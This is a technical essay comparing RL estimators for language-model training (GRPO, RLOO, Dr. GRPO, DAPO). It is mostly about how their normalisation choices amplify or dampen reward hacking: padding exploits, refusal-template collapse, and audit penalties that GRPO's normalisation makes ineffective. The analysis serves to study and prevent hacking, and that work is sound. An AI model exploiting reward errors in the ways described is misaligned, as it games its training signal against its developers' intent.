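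Here the advantage depends on the other prompts in the batch. With no KL penalty and a batch standard deviation of 0.5, a batch mean of 0.9 turns the four scores into advantages of −1.4, −1.0, −0.8 and +0.8. If the mean is 0.1, the advantages are +0.2, +0.6, +0.8 and +2.4, so the update pushes up the probability of even the worst summary. This is awkward with a preference reward model, whose scores are only meaningful relative to other responses to the same prompt.

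A variant, REINFORCE++-Baseline, samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean and then normalises over the batch. With the same batch standard deviation, the advantages are −0.8, −0.4, −0.2 and +1.4, again a multiple of the Dr. GRPO values. All prompts in the batch share one divisor, so their relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO.

### Bias, noise and group size

RLOO's baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, so the expected update is exactly the policy gradient. Dr. GRPO includes each response's own reward in the mean it uses as a baseline, which multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$ (three quarters for a group of four) without changing its direction. A batch-mean baseline has the same effect. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) derives a factor of $1-1/B$ for a batch of $B$ independently drawn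 prompts with one response each.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation adds little bias, because that value is nearly constant when batches are large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of only a few rewards, which changes from group to group even for the same prompt, so its expected update may not follow the gradient of average proxy reward.

Group size mostly affects noise. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, a perfect baseline would leave the advantages with that same variance. RLOO's estimated baseline raises it to

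$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,\sigma^2$$

which is twice the ideal for two responses, 1.33 times for four and 1.07 times for 16. Beyond about eight responses the baseline hardly improves, though averaging over more responses still makes the update itself less noisy. A batch-wide baseline has a different cost, because differences between prompts end up in the advantages. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 within prompts and average scores vary with one of 0.8 between prompts, the variance before normalisation is five times that of a perfect baseline.

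When all rewards in a group of $G$ responses are equal, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16. DAPO drops such groups from the batch, which saves computation. Preference scores rarely tie, so in RLHF even a group of four bad responses produces an update that favours whichever scored best. But if every response uses the same exploit and gets the same score, the advantages do not make the exploit less likely.

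### Reward scale and the optimiser

*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) presents ten methods, including GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, as special cases of one formula. It also shows that rescaling all rewards, say by a factor of 100, leaves the update unchanged under AdamW, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, because AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This holds if there is no KL penalty and the small constant that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero is negligible. Under those conditions, the factor of 4/3 between RLOO and Dr. GRPO has no effect.

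When the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the factor affects the penalty's strength relative to the raw scores. For groups of four, RLOO with $\beta=0.1$ produces the same AdamW update as Dr. GRPO with $\beta=0.075$. GRPO's factor differs between prompts, so the penalty's relative strength does too. On the four summaries, $\beta=0.1$ in GRPO is equivalent to $\beta=0.042$ in Dr. GRPO. A comparison of estimators at the same $\beta$ therefore also varies the amount of KL control.

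Fontana and colleagues also show that AdamW can push the policy past PPO's clipping limit, which is meant to stop a token's probability from changing too much when training takes several steps on one batch. Clipping sets the current gradient to zero, but AdamW also uses an average of earlier gradients, so it keeps moving the policy in the same direction.

### Dividing by response length

The proportionality result covers advantages, not whole updates. Every token contributes its own gradient term, and implementations differ in how they average these terms. Leaving clipping aside, the update for a group is

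$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{c_i}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$. The policy gradient requires the same $c_i$ for every response. Dr. GRPO uses a constant, such as the maximum length. GRPO uses the response's own length, $c_i=T_i$. DAPO uses the average length in the group, which treats long and short responses in a group alike but gives groups of long responses less weight per token.

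GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length, which biases length even if the reward is perfect. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.5, every token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.005, and every token of the long one −0.0005. Training suppresses the short answer more strongly, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Between two correct answers, the shorter one gets the stronger push, so correct answers tend to become shorter. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where all sequences have the same length and the division is harmless.

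Whether responses get longer or shorter overall depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that low accuracy lengthens responses and high accuracy shortens them. It predicts a modest effect in GRPO, where the positive and negative contributions roughly balance, and a larger one in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes shortening in a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, the model's shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed it to list fewer objects.

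The division also affects words shared by all responses. Suppose the first three summaries are 50 tokens long, the padded one is 200, and all four open with the same phrase. With a constant divisor, the pushes on this phrase cancel because the advantages sum to zero. This is correct because the group contains no other opening to compare it with. Fontana and colleagues prove that the cancellation fails once weights depend on length. Here the net weight on each shared token is $-0.7/50+0.7/200=-0.0105$, so the opening becomes less likely for a reason unrelated to its quality.

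Schwab shows that dividing by length can lower the expected reward. In his example, a model fails in 100 steps with probability 0.1, answers correctly in one step with probability 0.1, and answers correctly in 100 steps with probability 0.8. Dividing by length weights the short success so heavily that its probability rises mainly at the expense of the long success, and failure also becomes slightly more likely. This reversal requires the other outcomes to be at least 33 times as long as the short success, which is extreme for essays but not for a model that sometimes answers without reasoning.

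The harm from length normalisation can be temporary. In a larger simulated task where the average reward started at 0.855, the reward fell by 0.004 over the first 512 samples with length normalisation and rose by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 samples, the average reward was higher with length normalisation (0.971) than without it (0.955).

Schwab's analysis also shows a problem with combining a batch-wide baseline with division by length, as the published REINFORCE++ objective does. Suppose the reward model scores every answer to one prompt a point too high. With a constant divisor, this error adds only noise. With division by length, all those answers get an extra positive push, strongest per token for the short ones, so the expected update shortens answers to that prompt. Scoring every answer too low would lengthen them. Subtracting the group mean first removes the problem.

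### Which average to use

Practitioners disagree about how to prevent length growth. Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's default division by response length, and the policy-gradient formula supports that change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, instead attributes length growth to averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each response first, which is the GRPO default.

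The guide is right that long responses have more influence on the update when all tokens count equally. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the total weight of the correct responses is proportional to their average length, and the same holds for the incorrect ones. If wrong answers average 1,500 tokens and right ones 1,000, the penalties get 1.5 times the total weight of the rewards. The exact policy gradient has the same imbalance, because a longer response involves more choices of token, so the imbalance is better understood as a source of instability than as a bias, the term Huang and colleagues use.

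Their alternative averages over tokens separately within the correct and the incorrect responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in its group. They trained two models on two sets of maths problems with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six maths and coding benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model and training set | Average within each response | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
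|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Balanced averaging ranked first in three of the four settings, though sometimes by a margin too small to mean much. Averaging over all tokens is theoretically cleaner, but it ranked last in three. This is consistent with *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), which argues that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

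Huang and colleagues also cite a training loss that drifted above zero as evidence against averaging over all tokens. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the loss at the start of each update is the negative of the length-weighted average advantage. It is therefore positive whenever wrong answers are longer, whether or not the update does any harm.

### How much length growth the division explains

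Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward began rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO had similar accuracy and its incorrect answers were much shorter. Because both methods used the same reward, this is good evidence that the update rule caused part of the growth. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by response length.

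The bias probably explains much less of the growth in answer length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that prompted the debate. Liu and colleagues compared it with its base model on 500 maths questions. Excluding answers cut off at the length limit, correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias from dividing by length should lengthen incorrect answers and shorten correct ones.

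Smaller studies find the predicted asymmetry. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers at 212 tokens and lengthened incorrect ones from 281 to 295, but the sample was only 100 school maths problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

Length can also grow because longer reasoning helps. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DAPO's averaging, which doesn't divide by each response's length. Its responses still exceeded 12,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME, with 19.5% accuracy. Adding a length penalty cut them to about 6,600 tokens and raised accuracy to 24.7%. Still, across their experiments, the most common answer to a problem was more often correct when responses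 were longer. But individual responses also differed from that answer more often, and beyond some length this outweighed the gain.

### Telling it apart from a reward model that prefers length

In RLHF, responses may grow longer simply because the reward model scores long ones higher. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward models and preference datasets often favour length, and that much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer responses. To check for this bias, one can compare scores and lengths among responses to the same prompt, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) does for five reward models. Across prompts, the two can also correlate because some questions need longer answers.

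Quality should also be held fixed. When Li and colleagues used a frozen critic as the reward, its score fell as responses got longer, from 0.92 to 0.61 among correct responses and from 0.37 to 0.17 among incorrect ones. An exact answer check cannot show this trend within either group, because it gives every response in the group the same score.

Looking at which responses are growing also helps identify the cause. Dividing by length lengthens responses with negative advantages, while a reward model that scores longer responses higher gives them positive advantages, so the highest-scoring responses grow.

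The most convincing test changes either the update or the reward and keeps the other fixed. Liu and colleagues changed only the update, while Li and colleagues changed only the reward, correcting it for length at four strengths. Response length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% as the correction grew stronger. The policy therefore closely followed the reward's dependence on length, and even the full correction did not keep length stable.

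The two causes can also offset each other. In the four-summary example, the hack is 200 tokens long and the other summaries are 50 tokens each. The table shows the weight on each token, using the Dr. GRPO advantages with either divisor.

| Response | Length | Divided by own length | Divided by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −0.0080 | −0.0020 |
| 2 | 50 | −0.0040 | −0.0010 |
| 3 | 50 | −0.0020 | −0.0005 |
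| 4 (hack) | 200 | +0.0035 | +0.0035 |

With the constant divisor, the push towards the padded summary is four times stronger relative to the penalties on the others. If a reward model overrates padding, dividing by length reduces the effect of that error, so switching to Dr. GRPO could make responses longer. For a very short exploit, such as the single opening brace that AI judges wrongly rewarded, dividing by length instead strengthens the push on each token.

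These predictions follow from the formula, but the Dr. GRPO experiments could not test them because their rewards came from answer checks. Hu and colleagues trained with a preference reward model fitted to about 700,000 comparisons. Average response length varied little between methods, at 805 tokens with ReMax, 832 with REINFORCE++, 860 with GRPO and 866 with RLOO. ReMax uses the score of the model's greedy response as its baseline. The comparison did not include Dr. GRPO.

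## What dividing by the spread of rewards does to reward errors

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards doesn't change the ranking of responses to a prompt, but it changes how much that prompt counts relative to others. It magnifies small reward errors between nearly equal responses and caps the effect of very large ones.

### Near-ties and outliers

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.63. The best answer is 0.03 above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.0187, so its GRPO advantage is 1.60. The padded summary in the running example was 0.7 above its group's mean and got 1.67. GRPO therefore reinforces a lead of 0.03 almost as strongly as a lead of 0.7. On the Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer the best of these four answers to the runner-up only 50.7% of the time.

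At the other extreme, suppose one of eight responses scores +5 and the other seven score −1.

| Rewards in the group | Best response's lead over the mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.67 |
| −1 (seven times), +5 | 5.25 | 6.00 | 2.65 |

The 2.65 is the largest advantage that GRPO can give in a group of eight. To see why, write $d_i=r_i-\bar r$. These deviations sum to zero, so $d_1=-\sum_{j\ge 2}d_j$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

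$$d_1^2\le (G-1)\sum_{j\ge 2}d_j^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G\,d_1^2\le (G-1)\sum_{j=1}^{G}d_j^2=(G-1)\,G\,\sigma_G^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{|d_1|}{\sigma_G}\le\sqrt{G-1}$$

A response reaches this cap whenever it differs from a group of otherwise identical scores, whether by 6 points or by 0.006. A reward of +500 would have the same effect as +5. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation has a slightly lower cap, 2.47 for a group of eight.)

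The effect of dividing by the spread therefore depends on the type of reward error. When a reward model is occasionally wrong by a huge margin, the error's influence on each prompt is bounded under GRPO but unbounded under RLOO. A mild but consistent bias has far more influence under GRPO, because it decides the ranking wherever the responses are otherwise about equally good.

### How much noise the division lets in

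Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as true utility plus noise, $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise has variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards for a prompt is then about $\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. GRPO rescales this total to one on every prompt, so the noise contributes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

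to the variance of the advantages. Without the division it contributes $\tau^2$, however close the responses are.

To illustrate how large the difference can get, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on two prompts. The standard deviation of the responses' true quality is 0.4 on prompt A and 0.02 on prompt B.

| | Share of the variance that is noise | Total variance without division | Total variance with division |
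|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1.5% | 0.1625 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 86% | 0.0029 | 1 |
| Both together | – | 3% noise | 44% noise |

Dividing by the spread of rewards gives prompt B the same weight as prompt A, even though the reward model's scores for B contain almost no useful information. The division doesn't make either prompt noisier in itself.

Purely random noise partly cancels over many prompts because it favours a different kind of response each time, but a shared bias doesn't. Suppose a reward model adds 0.03 to any answer that ends with an offer of further help. This hardly matters on prompts with clearly better and worse answers. On prompts with near-ties, it determines which answer scores highest, and GRPO then reinforces that answer as strongly as if it were clearly better. Because the bias always favours offers of help, dividing by the spread could turn this trivial bias into a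 habit of ending answers that way.

Near-ties also become more common during training, because the policy's answers grow more alike. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GRPO cut the number of meaningfully different answers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to the same prompt from 5.28 to 2.08. If the scores converge too, noise makes up more of their spread as training goes on.

### Experiments that remove the division

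The same paper has the ablation closest to ordinary RLHF. Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a preference reward model. They ran plain GRPO and two versions that multiply the reward by a diversity score. One score counts four-word sequences that no other response in the group contains. The other, which they call DARLING, uses a classifier to check whether responses differ in meaning. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. Each table cell shows the result with the division first, then without it.

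| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard creative writing (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The Arena-Hard figures have error bars of roughly three to four points, so no single gap between them is conclusive, but the pattern across all nine results is hard to attribute to chance in the judging. These results aren't direct evidence about reward hacking, because Li and colleagues didn't compare proxy reward with a gold model during training, and the higher win rates could reflect faster learning as well as fewer exploited errors.

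They report that the division makes little difference on maths problems with exact answer checks. They attribute this to the absence of noise, but pass-or-fail scores also limit how small the spread can get. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one answer is right and 0.5 if four are, so GRPO's multiplier for the first group is only 1.5 times its multiplier for the second. Continuous scores have no such limit, and in the near-tie above the multiplier is 22 times the one in the running example.

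In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of rewards in maths training depends on problem difficulty. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard problem sets. On the easy set, the models soon gave nearly uniform answers and the spread of rewards collapsed. Removing the division there made training more stable and improved accuracy. On the hard set, the spread stayed large and removing the division changed little.

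Liu and colleagues then kept the group mean as the baseline and compared two divisors, the standard deviation of the group and that of the whole batch. The batch-wide divisor clearly did better. We would expect this if the problem lies in the relative weights of prompts, since a shared divisor does not change them. But they measured only accuracy on maths benchmarks, so this result too is about learning rather than hacking.

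In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied writing and instruction-following tasks, where most of the reward came from language-model judges. They subtracted the group mean from each reward and multiplied the result by 6 for every group, which matches GRPO's scaling when a group's standard deviation is 0.167. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, reward rose faster and peaked higher with the fixed multiplier than with GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

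This is weak evidence that removing the division protects against reward hacking. The curve shows the training reward, so a higher peak could mean either better answers or more exploitation of the judge. The fixed 6 probably matters little in itself, because Weng and colleagues trained with Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the overall scale of the gradient, and used a KL coefficient of only 0.001.

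In these comparisons, only Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim to reduce reward hacking. Their paper on image generation, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, points out that the usual image reward models give almost the same score to every image for a prompt, so the differences that GRPO magnifies may be only noise.

The paper compares its method, SLAS, with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models. On FLUX.1 Dev, a model with 12 billion parameters, DanceGRPO lowered the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, from 0.66 to 0.54. SLAS raised it slightly, to 0.67, and reached higher training rewards than DanceGRPO. This is decent evidence that SLAS leads to less hacking, since it gained more proxy reward without lowering an independent measure. On a second benchmark with long prompts, however, SLAS scored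 68.3, below the untrained model's 69.2 but above DanceGRPO's 65.7.

SLAS changes three things at once, so the gain can't be credited to dropping the division alone. It removes the per-prompt standard deviation, divides by the batch-wide one instead, and raises each advantage to a power:

$$\hat A_i=\operatorname{sign}(r_i-\bar r)\,|r_i-\bar r|^{1+\gamma}$$

The power shrinks small advantages relative to large ones, because Sun and colleagues assume that large advantages are safer. That assumption fails in the running example, where the hack has the largest advantage. With $\gamma=1$, the advantages −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.7 become −0.16, −0.04, −0.01 and +0.49, so the ratio of the hack's advantage to the largest penalty rises from 1.75 to about 3. The power therefore suppresses errors in near-ties but gives more relative weight to exploits that score very high, whose advantages GRPO's division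 caps.

### The case for dividing

The best argument for GRPO's division is that it works as a step size for each prompt. Without the division, a prompt whose rewards vary little produces a small gradient, and the policy barely learns from it. AdamW doesn't fix this because it rescales the gradient after summing over all the prompts, so a prompt with a small gradient still contributes little relative to the rest.

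Pass-or-fail rewards make the effect easy to see. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and for large groups the expected update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

GRPO therefore maximises a stretched version of the success rate, in which going from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. This makes sense for someone who trusts the answer check and wants a model to make progress on problems it rarely solves. But it also gives extra weight to rare successes, whether the answers are correct or wrongly accepted. A lone success among eight gets 2.65 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times without the division. Lyu and colleagues saw AI judges accept junk answers to hard problems, and those answers benefited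 in this way from being rare.

The disagreement is about what a small spread means. When the reward comes from a reliable check, a small spread means the policy nearly always fails or succeeds, and a larger step on the few exceptions is useful. A small spread from a preference reward model often means the differences are too small for the model to distinguish reliably. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, and whether to divide should probably depend on the reward.

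Most GRPO code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and increasing that constant is a possible compromise. Setting it to about the noise level of the reward model, say 0.1, lowers the advantage of the best answer in the near-tie from 1.60 to 0.25, but lowers the advantage of the hack in the running example only from 1.67 to 1.35. This would reduce the effect of noise in near-ties but do little about a confident error.

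### When the reward depends on chance

So far the division has only changed how much weight each prompt gets. When the same response can receive different rewards, the division can also change which response the policy learns to prefer. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this in models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the best strategy was to state the true probability.

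Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group has two responses, one predicting 75% and the other 85%. If the event happens, the 85% prediction scores higher by 0.125. If it doesn't, the 85% prediction scores lower by 0.511. On average the two nearly balance:

$$0.8\times 0.125-0.2\times 0.511\approx -0.002$$

GRPO scales both gaps to the same size. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other gets −1, so the 85% prediction has an expected advantage of $0.8-0.2=+0.6$. Because the occasional large loss now counts no more than each gain, training reinforces overconfidence.

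Bereket and Leskovec tested this on synthetic data and on a biology task, where Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Method | Synthetic data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
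| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO drove the model's probabilities to the lowest or highest value it could output. Removing only the division by the spread of rewards closes the gap in both settings, which makes this the cleanest ablation of that term so far. The result is more worrying because the reward was correct, and the estimator alone produced behaviour that the reward was designed to discourage. Accuracy barely differed between the methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

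### Why a bigger penalty for a caught hack doesn't help

The same arithmetic applies to a common defence against reward hacking, in which developers audit some responses and give a large negative reward to any exploit they catch. Suppose one response in a group of eight uses an exploit and the other seven all get the same score. The exploit scores 1 point above the others if the audit misses it and 100 points below them if the audit catches it. The audit catches 10% of exploits.

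On raw rewards, the exploit is a terrible bet, with an expected lead of $0.9\times1-0.1\times100=-9.1$. Under GRPO, an exploit that slips through is a lone outlier and gets +2.65, and one that the audit catches is also a lone outlier and gets −2.65. Its expected advantage is

$$0.9\times 2.65-0.1\times 2.65=+2.12$$

The policy learns to use the exploit, and raising the penalty from 100 to a million doesn't change that. In this example, GRPO would discourage exploits only if the audit caught more than half of them.

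Groups in which all the honest responses score the same are an extreme case. If the seven honest responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, an undetected exploit gets an advantage of only +1.53, while a heavily penalised one still gets close to −2.65. The break-even detection rate falls to 37%, which still requires a lot of auditing. RLOO and Dr. GRPO preserve the size of the penalty, so a large penalty can make up for rare detection. However, their updates are noisy because one caught exploit can dominate a batch.

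The choice of estimator stops mattering once every response to a prompt uses the exploit. Which ones the audit catches is then random, and the group contains no honest response to reinforce.

### Adding several rewards together

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for format. Dividing the total by its standard deviation does not balance them, so the reward with the largest spread still dominates the advantages. If that reward is easy to exploit, the policy mostly learns the exploit.

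The division also hides how many rewards a response has earned. For example, suppose GRPO scores a group of two responses on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response earns neither. If the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2, but the advantages are −1 and +1 in either case.

Two variants of GRPO, MO-GRPO and GDPO, address this by normalising each reward within the group before adding them up, so no reward can dominate just because its numbers are larger. GDPO then normalises the sum over the batch. In the two-response example, before any batch normalisation, passing both checks now gives ±2 and passing one gives ±1.

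However, separate normalisation brings back the near-tie problem for each reward. Suppose four responses have these scores for helpfulness and format:

| Response | Helpfulness | Format | GRPO on the sum | Each normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −1.47 | −2.04 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.34 | +1.37 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | +1.09 | +0.52 |

A format difference of 0.01 has turned a response with below-average helpfulness into the best in the group. Plain GRPO cannot change the ranking this way, because it multiplies all the totals by the same number. Separate normalisation is therefore safest when each reward is either clearly different between responses or exactly tied, as with pass-or-fail checks, and riskiest with continuous scores from a judge. Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by putting each component on a fixed scale from 0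 to 1 before averaging, which makes the components comparable without magnifying small gaps.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on the same exploitable reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three estimators on a reward they built to be exploited. Their Qwen3-VL models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The reward used no human preferences and ignored both the image and the question. It gave +5 for one exact refusal, "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and essentially −1 for everything else.

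A much larger model then judged 500 test responses and counted a response as a hack if, for instance, it refused a harmless request. The judge also compared responses with those the model gave before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Hacking rate | Worse than before, all prompts | Worse than before, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across model sizes | 62–75% | – |
| RLOO | 67–68% across model sizes | 62–85% | 79.5% (2B), 86.1% (8B) |
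| DAPO | 67.2% (2B), 48.5% (4B), 45.5% (8B) | – | 78.2% (2B), 73.9% (8B) |

Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable and that developers should avoid RLOO. They attribute the difference to compression, because GRPO's normalisation dilutes the extreme +5 while RLOO passes it on in full. This explanation has several problems, although the numbers at the start of this section, 2.65 against 6.0, seem to fit it well.

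Compression can't change the signs or relative sizes of the advantages within a prompt, so the refusal phrase has the only positive advantage in its group under both methods. GRPO reduces only the overall size of the update, and AdamW largely cancels that reduction. The appendix doesn't name the optimiser, but AdamW is the usual choice for this kind of training.

With the overall scale gone, only the relative weights of prompts remain, and their effects are mixed. If a prompt's weight is the sum of its positive advantages, a prompt where one response in eight uses the phrase gets 44% of the weight of a prompt where four in eight do under RLOO, and 66% under GRPO. So GRPO gives relatively more weight to prompts where the phrase is still rare, which should help the phrase spread.

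Prompts where no response contains the phrase have the opposite effect. Under the full scoring rule in the appendix, a response containing "sorry" or "cannot" without the exact phrase scores +1, and a response longer than 15 words loses 0.5 for every five extra words, so ordinary answers can differ in score because of their length. Suppose that on one prompt four answers score −1 and four slightly longer ones score −2. A prompt with one +5 and seven −1 has 2.6 times the weight of this one under RLOO, but only 0.66 times the weight under GRPO. This dilution could slow the spread of the phrase, but the competing prompts teach the model to write shorter answers, which does little to discourage an eight-word template.

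DAPO fits the explanation less well. It divides by the group's standard deviation just as GRPO does, yet with the 2-billion-parameter model its hacking rate was 67.2%, almost the same as RLOO's, so the division alone did not protect GRPO at that size. According to the appendix, DAPO differed from GRPO only in how it averaged the loss over tokens and in its clipping range. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits for its improvement in larger models, but the appendix lists a single value of 0.2.

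The settings leave other explanations open. All three methods used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, a β of 0.04 and eight responses per prompt, and trained for two passes over 500 prompts. But the RLOO runs put the KL penalty inside the reward, and at the same β, GRPO's penalty is about twice as strong relative to the raw reward in a group with one +5 and seven −1. This difference in strength probably isn't decisive, since a β of 0.04 is tiny next to a reward gap of 6.

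The appendix lists no random seeds or repeated runs. Sampling error on 500 responses is about four points either way, so it can't explain the gap between GRPO and RLOO. The gap also recurs across model sizes, which makes it somewhat less likely to be the result of one lucky run. Run-to-run variation could explain DAPO's single surprising value at each size.

A simpler reading is that the methods moved towards the same outcome at different speeds. With the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest, then DAPO, then GRPO. Hacking is almost the only way to earn this reward, so a slower learner will look more robust at any fixed stopping point. The final hacking rates also fit this reading. A model that refuses everything is wrong only on the prompts that deserve an answer, so its hacking rate has a ceiling near the share of such prompts. RLOO at every model size and DAPO at the smallest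 ended between 67% and 68%, which looks a lot like that ceiling. Yao and colleagues also report near-total collapse onto the template in their worst runs.

A fairer test would compare the methods at equal proxy reward, on a reward that the model can also raise without hacking. The result so far supports only the claim that GRPO took longer to collapse with these settings. Changing the reward reduced hacking in a separate set of GRPO runs with the smallest model. The rate fell from 42.6% to 25.5% when the reward compared responses with a reference answer as well as checking whether the model refused.

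### Whether per-prompt normalisation invites hacking

Hu and colleagues argue the opposite in *REINFORCE++*. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, optimising too hard within a single prompt can lead to reward hacking and poor generalisation, especially when the responses are similar. Hu and colleagues therefore normalise over the whole batch.

The near-tie arithmetic supports part of this. Similar responses have a small spread, so dividing by it gives tiny reward differences as much weight as large ones. The divisor causes this problem, not the comparison of responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the group mean doesn't magnify differences, and Hu and colleagues' own variant, REINFORCE++-Baseline, still does it but divides by the spread across the whole batch. This combination also did best in Liu and colleagues' maths experiments.

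There is little evidence to justify the word "hacking" here. The main demonstration in *REINFORCE++* is that GRPO can master a handful of competition problems and then do badly on new ones. With an exact answer check, that is overfitting, because the model earned its reward by giving right answers and the proxy matched the true reward on the training problems. Overfitting and hacking may well share a cause in low-diversity groups, but the remedy for one need not work for the other.

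Direct comparisons also have mixed results. The image experiments of Sun and colleagues support dropping the per-prompt divisor, and the experiments of Yao and colleagues support keeping it, though neither set isolates its effect. These results may be compatible, because GRPO magnifies the small differences between image reward models' nearly tied scores but caps the refusal reward's one enormous outlier. Preference reward models can fail in both ways, so before choosing a divisor it makes sense to look at the spread of scores within groups and have people check samples of both the near-ties and the outliers.

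## When a reward error flips the sign of an advantage

A reward error can flip the sign of an advantage, which no choice of divisor can do. The update then pushes the model in the wrong direction, whereas an advantage twice as large as it should be makes a correct update too large.

A response's probability can still move against the sign of its advantage if the updates for other responses outweigh its own. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and advantages of +0.10, −0.375 and +0.05, and the model has one logit for each. After a small step, the third response becomes less likely despite its positive advantage, because the first gains so much probability.

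### One inflated score, three wrong signs

In the running example, the reward model misjudged only the padded summary, but three advantages have a different sign than they would under the true rewards.

| Response | True reward | True advantage | Proxy advantage | Sign |
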